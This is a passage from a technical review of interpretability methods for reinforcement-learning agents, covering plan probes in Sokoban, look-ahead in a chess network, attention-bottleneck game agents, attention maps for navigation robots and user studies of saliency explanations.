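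Bush and colleagues therefore rewrote the Sokoban agent's plans. They used 200 levels to redirect the agent's path and another 200 to redirect a box. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the internal values at squares on the short route, and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. Each cell below gives the range across the network's three layers.

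| What the researchers redirected | Took the long route, probe's patterns | Took the long route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's path | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The researchers changed only the internal plan, not the board, and the agent usually followed the new plan to the end, which is much stronger evidence than a picture. Part of the effect may be more local, since they repeated the "never" pattern at every step and could have just been keeping the agent off those squares. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans was weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a decoded plan changed from a blocked route to a workable one.

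Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained how a network of the same design could do this evaluation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found sets of internal values that represent future moves, where each set covers one direction and has one value per square. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the path and cancel it, so another path can replace it.

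They tested this account by erasing what these path channels had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. There were 59 path channels and 37 others, but erasing only 37 path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%. After the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

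Their results show that a probe can rely partly on values that accompany an agent's plan but don't drive its actions. When they altered the agent's planned movements through a probe's patterns, the agent took the intended action in only 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% when they altered the path channels directly.

### One attention weight in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested attention itself in the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the program's separate search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. Each of the 64 squares is a token, so each attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

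The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the internal values for one square into a run on the original board, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In one of the middle layers, the average effect was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the first move's destination and the square that differed between the boards, even the most influential of the other squares had a much smaller effect.

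They patched the heads one at a time and found one that mattered far more than the others. It often gave a large weight to the third move's destination when the query came from the first move's destination. Setting this one weight to zero reduced the odds of the correct move, in more than 10% of the puzzles, by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

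The Box-World study lacks an experiment like this one. Here, the attention pattern suggested that the network used a particular connection, and changing the weight confirmed it. The attention pattern alone would have been unreliable evidence, because the crucial weight was the largest in its head in only 29.8% of the puzzles. A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained network.

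Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle and chose puzzles that were likely to need looking ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to positions with two first moves that were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. Cruz also found weak effects from moves as far ahead as the seventh. He could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, and the important attention head responded to particular patterns of moves and captures.

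### Looking ahead without acting on it

Cruz found that the same attention head linked the third move to the first even in puzzles where the network went on to play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined how this happens by calculating which move the network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have chosen the correct move after an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move.

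The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square still had a large effect, and zeroing the crucial attention weight still made the correct move less likely. The late layers had shifted towards safer moves, often replacing a winning sacrifice with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the internal values to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

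Even a confirmed look-ahead mechanism can therefore fail to explain the action. A crowd robot might plan a route between two pedestrians and then brake because its later layers raise the score for braking. To check for this, a researcher could train a probe to predict which side of a group the robot will pass two seconds later, then change that prediction inside the network. If the robot changes sides, the prediction helps to steer it. If it brakes either way, the researcher could check the preferred action after each layer to find where it switches to braking.

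## Can design or training make attention more trustworthy?

The agents described so far learned their attention weights as a by-product of earning reward, and researchers interpreted the weights afterwards. Some engineers have tried to make such interpretations more reliable by limiting what the policy can receive or by training the attention map itself. These changes solve some of the problems with interpreting attention but create new ones.

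### A controller that receives ten positions

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built a game-playing agent that has to act on the positions of ten small squares of the screen. At each time step:

1. The agent shrinks the image to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels.
2. It computes a query and a key, each with four numbers, from the colours in each patch. There are no value vectors.
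3. A softmax turns the scores into a table of 529 × 529 weights. Each row adds up to 1, as if each patch had one vote to divide among all the patches, including itself.
4. The agent adds up each column to count the votes for each patch, and keeps the ten patches with the most.
5. It passes the coordinates of their centres, 20 numbers in all, to a small recurrent network called the controller, which chooses the action.

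Picking the top ten gives no useful gradient, so the researchers used an evolution strategy instead of the usual DRL methods. This strategy tries many variations of a network and moves towards those that score best.

The agent has only 3,667 adjustable parameters. In a car-racing game, it averaged 914 points over 100 tests, where 900 counts as solving the game. In a task based on the game Doom, monsters throw fireballs and the agent earns a point for every step it survives. The agent averaged 1,125 points on this task, above the 750 needed to solve it.

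In the racing game, most of the selected patches lay on the edges of the road and shifted to the bends before the car had to turn. In Doom, the patches fell on fireballs and monsters, but also on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the picture of the player's face. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses the panel as a fixed point for judging how far away the fireballs are.

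That is possible, but the agent must select ten patches even when only two fireballs are in view. Some patches may only fill the list, much as attention sinks absorb surplus weight. A panel that never moves always has the same coordinates, which the controller could store in its own parameters. One could test this by replacing the panel's coordinates with random ones in the trained agent and checking whether it gets hit more often.

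### What the bottleneck guarantees

The controller's only information about the current image is the positions of the ten selected patches. This is an advantage over ordinary attention because an unselected patch can't reach the controller through a residual connection, and a selected patch can't have an unusually large or small value vector.

Unselected patches can still affect the action, though, because they vote. Here is an invented case with four patches, in which the agent keeps the top two:

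| Votes from | For fireball | For wall | For panel | For floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireball | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wall | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Panel | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Floor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The agent selects the fireball and the panel. Suppose a new floor texture moves half a vote from the panel to the wall. The wall now has 1.4 votes and the panel 0.6, so the controller receives the wall's position instead of the panel's. The floor has changed the controller's input even though the agent didn't select it.

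The controller also has a memory, so it may be dodging a fireball that was among the ten patches half a second ago but no longer is.

Selection also doesn't guarantee that a patch matters. The controller can learn to ignore any of its 20 inputs, and the pictures don't show which ones it ignores. Patches with more votes appear in a brighter white, but the controller never receives the vote counts. They can affect it only by determining which patches make the list and in what order.

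Tang and colleagues provided better evidence than the pictures by retesting the trained agent in altered scenery. With a new floor texture, it scored 1,120 in Doom, almost the same as before, while a rival agent that compresses the whole image fell from 959 to 218. So the floor's votes probably mattered little. With higher walls, the score of Tang's agent fell to 934, a larger drop than chance would usually produce, which suggests that it did use the walls. The researchers acknowledge that they chose changes that suit attention-based methods and did not alter the important objects.

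The agent failed under other changes. When the researchers drew a fake second lane beside the road, it crossed over and drove there. They say much of the agent's success in altered scenes comes from "attending to the right thing, rather than from logical reasoning".

Tang and colleagues also trained agents from scratch with the grass replaced by random noise. These agents selected only patches of noise, never the road. Yet they averaged 577 points with ten patches and 660 with twenty, which is poor driving but far better than the −58 scored by the agent trained on grass. The noise covered everything except the road and the car, so its position also indicated where the road wasn't, and the researchers call the result a "noise-avoiding policy". Anyone looking at the picture of selected patches would think the noise had distracted the agents, because the picture correctly shows what the controller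 received but not how the controller used it.

### Selecting one object

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto (2025) replaced the square patches with connected regions of similar colour. The agent reduces the image to at most eight colours, groups touching pixels of the same colour, and describes each region by 11 numbers, including its colour, area and shape. It then selects one region and passes the position of its centre to the controller.

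This agent has 1,406 parameters, 62% fewer than the patch version. It did as well or better on the same two tasks after 2.6 times less training time. To make the comparison fair, Pinto retrained the patch version for the same shorter time.

An agent that selects only one region has no quota to fill, so a selection like the status panel is harder to dismiss as filler. Pinto also explains how a controller can act on a position without any information about what is there. The attention and the controller evolve together, so if the attention always selects the road, the controller can treat every position it receives as the road's position. This fails if the attention switches to something else, because the controller receives no signal that it has switched.

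A highlighted region is less specific than a highlighted patch. The centre of a region depends on its whole shape, and the centre of a sharply curved road can lie on the grass. Highlighting the road therefore doesn't show which bend the car was responding to. Reducing the colours can also hide a hazard. A grey pillar in front of a grey wall may merge with the wall, so that the agent can't select the pillar separately.

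*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) addresses a different problem, the way overlapping filters mix neighbouring parts of the image before attention. Its agent uses filters that don't overlap before the attention step and overlapping ones after it, so each attention weight belongs to its own square of the image. Across 57 Atari games, the agent performed about as well as an ordinary convolutional network with attention.

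The researchers' attention map multiplies the features at each location by a weight but doesn't remove any. A location with a tenth of the largest weight still passes on a tenth of its signal, and later layers can amplify it. They judged the maps by eye, noting that the field has no standard benchmark for interpretability. Still, a map that lines up with the image is easier to test because it shows which pixels to change.

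### Adding attention to a finished policy

An engineer may want an attention map for a policy that already works. *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* (Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a household robot that drives through a furnished room. The robot's Q-network chooses between going forward, turning left and turning right. Its input is a simplified image with one colour each for furniture, wall and floor.

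After training the Q-network, the researchers froze it and attached an attention branch, a second set of layers that takes the Q-network's image features as input. They trained this branch to predict which action the Q-network would choose. The branch's last convolutional layer produces one map for each of the three actions, and the attention map is the average of these maps.

Freezing the Q-network means that the robot drives exactly as well as before, but also that the attention map plays no part in the driving. The map explains how the branch predicts the robot's action, and the branch may predict it from something that the Q-network doesn't use.

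Suppose the Q-network turns left whenever there is furniture on the right, and in the training room there is nearly always open floor on the left when there is furniture on the right. The branch could learn to predict these turns from the open floor. It would copy the Q-network almost perfectly, but its map would highlight the floor when the robot was avoiding a table. Averaging the three maps is another problem, because it mixes evidence for turning left with evidence for turning right.

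Maruyama and colleagues gave the network the same image with different goal directions. The map highlighted furniture on whichever side the goal was. Like the result with the pillars in Yang and colleagues' experiment, this shows what affects the map but not how the highlighted regions affect the robot's behavior.

They also erased the brightest regions of the image step by step and checked how often the predicted action still matched the Q-network's original choice. The match rate fell faster than when they erased random regions or those highlighted by a rival method, VisualBackProp. This is a sensible test, but the researchers describe the scores as those of the attention branch. If the branch made the predictions, the test shows only that the branch depends on the bright regions. Running the frozen Q-network on the same altered images would show, without further training, whether the robot's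 own choices depend on those regions.

### Weights learned from human gaze

In *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks with Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted a robot to weight pedestrians as people do. (A different team built the 2018 crowd robot with self-attention.) Volunteers used a joystick to steer a robot through recordings of real crowds, seen from above, while the researchers tracked their gaze. The researchers gave large weights to pedestrians near where a volunteer was looking, then used about 1,700 such examples to train a small network that predicts the weights from everyone's position and velocity. A separate value network, trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, uses the predicted weights to combine information about the crowd.

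They compared the predicted weights with human gaze using two measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when two sets of weights are identical and grows as they become more different. It is usually written as Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p stands for the gaze weights and q for the predicted weights. The correlation coefficient is 1 when the two sets rise and fall together in exact proportion.

| Weights | Divergence from gaze (lower is closer) | Correlation with gaze (higher is closer) |
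|---|---|---|
| Trained on gaze | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Distance rule | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Self-attention from the 2018 robot | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Both measures are useful because correlation ignores how strongly the weights differ. Suppose the gaze weights for three people are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Predicted weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 have a correlation of 0.997 with the gaze weights, and so do the nearly equal predictions 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. But the divergence is 0.04 for the first set and 0.18 for the second.

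Both measures in the researchers' comparison rank the methods in the same order. As expected, the network trained on gaze came closest to human gaze, but self-attention was hardly closer than a rule based only on distance. The 2018 robot's attention weights may look sensible to people largely because people also watch whoever is near.

The researchers then trained robots that differed only in how they weighted the crowd, and tested each one 2,500 times.

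| Weighting | Average success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on gaze | 73.5% | 11.2 s |
| Equal weights | 70.0% | 10.6 s |
| Self-attention | 67.0% | 12.6 s |
| Distance rule | 66.5% | 11.5 s |

Gaze-trained weights had the highest success rate in all five test settings, which is decent evidence that they help. But equal weights came second, beating self-attention by an average of three percentage points. Self-attention beat equal weights only in the most crowded setting, with about 30 people in view, where it succeeded in 43.1% of tests, compared with 38.7% for equal weights.

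The gaze-trained weights are plausible by design, but they are poor evidence about the robot's decisions because the network that produces them learned only from where people look. It would produce the same weights for any given scene even if the value network had learned to ignore the crowd completely. Ordinary attention weights at least depend on what the agent learned from its rewards.

The design makes it easy to test the robot by swapping two pedestrians' weights, because the weights enter the value network from outside. Chen and colleagues (2019) compared whole robots instead, so their results show that human-like weights can improve navigation, but they don't show which pedestrian caused a particular turn.

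### Attention trained on annotated frames

Ji, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Explain* (2025), trained attention to match human labels while the agent was learning to play. People first marked the important objects in a set of Atari frames, such as the ball and the two paddles in Pong. The researchers trained a network called the attention guider on these frames, and it then supplied labels for every new frame. Their agent, Concept-PPO, learns from two objectives at once:

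total loss = reinforcement learning loss + ψ × explanation loss

The explanation loss grows as the agent's attention departs from the guider's labels, and ψ sets the weight of this loss. One attention step weights the image patches, and a second links each patch to concepts such as "ball". This produces a picture with each object in its own colour.

Concept-PPO scored 20.2 in Pong, where 21 is perfect, compared with 20.6 for an ordinary agent. In the five other games, it scored 18% to 76% higher than the ordinary agent. These averages cover only five test episodes per game. The researchers also did not train the new network without the guidance, so the improvement could come from the network's design rather than the guidance.

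Ji and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the explanations are faithful. The agent's score for each action is a weighted sum over the concepts:

score of action i = Σ (γ_c × β_c,i)

Here β_c,i is a fixed number that measures how strongly concept c favours action i, and γ_c is the average attention to concept c over the patches. No layers follow, so γ_c determines how much concept c contributes. This is a clear improvement on attention weights that pass through several more layers before the agent acts.

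But averaging over the patches discards their positions. Suppose the image has 336 patches and the ball covers one. If the attention matched the labels exactly, the ball's average would be 1/336 whether the ball was at the top or the bottom. The agent could not then use the ball's position to choose between moving up and down, which it must do to play Pong well.

Since Concept-PPO plays Pong very well, the information about where to move must be in something the labels don't specify, unless the software differs from the printed formula. It could be in small variations in the weights on the ball, or in the weights on the background. The coloured picture would then show the ball correctly but omit the differences that determine the move. The argument about γ_c supports claims about each concept's total, but not the interpretation of the picture.

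According to a second proposition, a patch judged irrelevant gets almost no weight for any concept. This also conflicts with the softmax as printed, which makes each patch's concept weights add up to 1. With three concepts, a patch with all its information removed would get a weight of one third for each.

Training attention on labels can also hide what the agent uses. In the researchers' user study, 75% of participants thought the cross hair in the tank game BattleZone was important, but only 20% thought Concept-PPO focused on it. The annotators had not marked the cross hair. The agent may have ignored it, or may have learned to leave it dark in the attention picture while other parts of the network used it. A reader can't tell which from the picture, because training rewarded a dark cross hair in either case.

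The same problem would affect a drone. Thomas and colleagues criticised their drone's attention for missing an opening beside the walls. Training the attention weights to fall on openings would have improved the attention map, but the drone might have kept steering by something else, and the researchers would have lost a possible warning sign.

Guidance could also work as intended, since attention weights are part of the computation and may push the agent to use the marked objects. Researchers could test this by moving or removing those objects, whereas a higher score for similarity to human attention wouldn't show that the agent uses them.

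### What people gain from seeing the maps

The user study by Ji and colleagues included real attention weights, which is unusual. Thirty participants watched videos from three games with four kinds of explanation: Concept-PPO, two types of saliency map, and the four attention heads of Mott and colleagues' Atari agent. More than 70% preferred Concept-PPO in every game. Between 18% and 50% of participants could not tell what one of the older agent's heads was focusing on, depending on the game and the head.

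These results are good evidence that people find raw attention heads hard to read. The preference for Concept-PPO is less informative, because participants were asked which explanation best matched their own opinions and linked regions to the predefined concepts. Only Concept-PPO had learned those concepts, and participants had seen its colour code. They were not asked to predict what an agent would do next.

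*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested saliency maps, which it calls attention, rather than attention weights. Akula and Zhu divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them the predictions of a network that identifies birds in photographs. Eight groups also saw some kind of explanation, and five of those eight saw saliency maps.

The researchers measured trust by whether people could predict which images the network would get right. This is a good measure because people score better if they distrust the network when it is about to fail. The groups with saliency maps did no better than the group with no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation did help, one based on concepts such as stripes and one showing what change to the image would have led to a different answer. This gives reason to doubt that heat maps help people, whatever produces them, but the result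 may not carry over to agents that steer, because a bird classifier makes only single decisions.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, showed 133 people short videos of Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Some videos showed typical moments, and others showed moments when the agent's best action was much better than its second best. Half the participants also saw green saliency maps. All participants chose the better player in each of three pairs of agents and said which objects mattered most to each agent.

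Which moments people saw mattered more than whether they saw saliency maps. Without maps, people who saw the selected moments chose correctly in 2.1 of the 3 comparisons on average, compared with 1.63 for those who saw typical moments. Adding maps made no significant difference to these choices or to how well people named the important objects. For typical moments, the average score for naming objects dropped from 1.5 to 0.73 with maps, but the researchers tested only for improvements.

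Weak evidence suggested that the maps helped people describe strategies in their own words, but fewer than a third of participants' justifications mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because they took its spread-out highlighting as a sign that it considered more information, but the agent had not yet learned what was important. Huber and colleagues also report that two earlier studies that asked people to predict an agent's actions found no clear benefit from saliency maps.

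*Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to robot navigation. Twenty-four people in virtual reality watched a robot drive past furniture, using a policy trained with DRL on laser distance readings. In some trials, objects had glowing outlines, which were thicker when the robot's speed was more sensitive to small changes in the readings. After three seconds the robot stopped, and participants ranked five objects by their importance to the robot.

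The average agreement between people's rankings and the correct one, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them. Ignoring ties, this means people put about 76% of object pairs in the right order instead of 71%. But the "correct" ranking came from the same gradient scores that set the thickness of the outlines, so the result shows that people could read the display, not that they understood the robot. People also did surprisingly well without outlines, probably by choosing objects that were close to the robot or in front of it.

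The outlines covered only the robot's speed, not its turns, and didn't show whether an object made the robot speed up or slow down. Participants rated how well they could understand and predict the robot at 5.5 out of 7 with the outlines and 4.6 with no display. The rating was also 5.5 when they saw only the scanner's rays, which contained no explanation of the policy. Neither display had a significant effect on trust.

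| Study | What people saw | Attention weights? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Atari agents | Yes, alongside saliency maps | People preferred the attention trained on labels |
| Akula and Zhu | A bird classifier | No, saliency maps | No gain in trust over no explanation |
| Huber and colleagues | Pac-Man agents | No, saliency maps | No significant gain in either task |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | A navigating robot | No, gradient scores | Better ranking of objects, no significant effect on trust |

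None of these studies tested whether attention weights help someone predict a robot's next move. A direct test would show some operators the real weights of a robot driving through a crowd, others human-like weights that play no part in its driving, and the rest no weights at all. The operators would then predict which way the robot was about to turn and say whether they would take over. If the human-like weights made operators more confident but no more accurate, those operators would be less likely to step in when the robot was about to hit someone.
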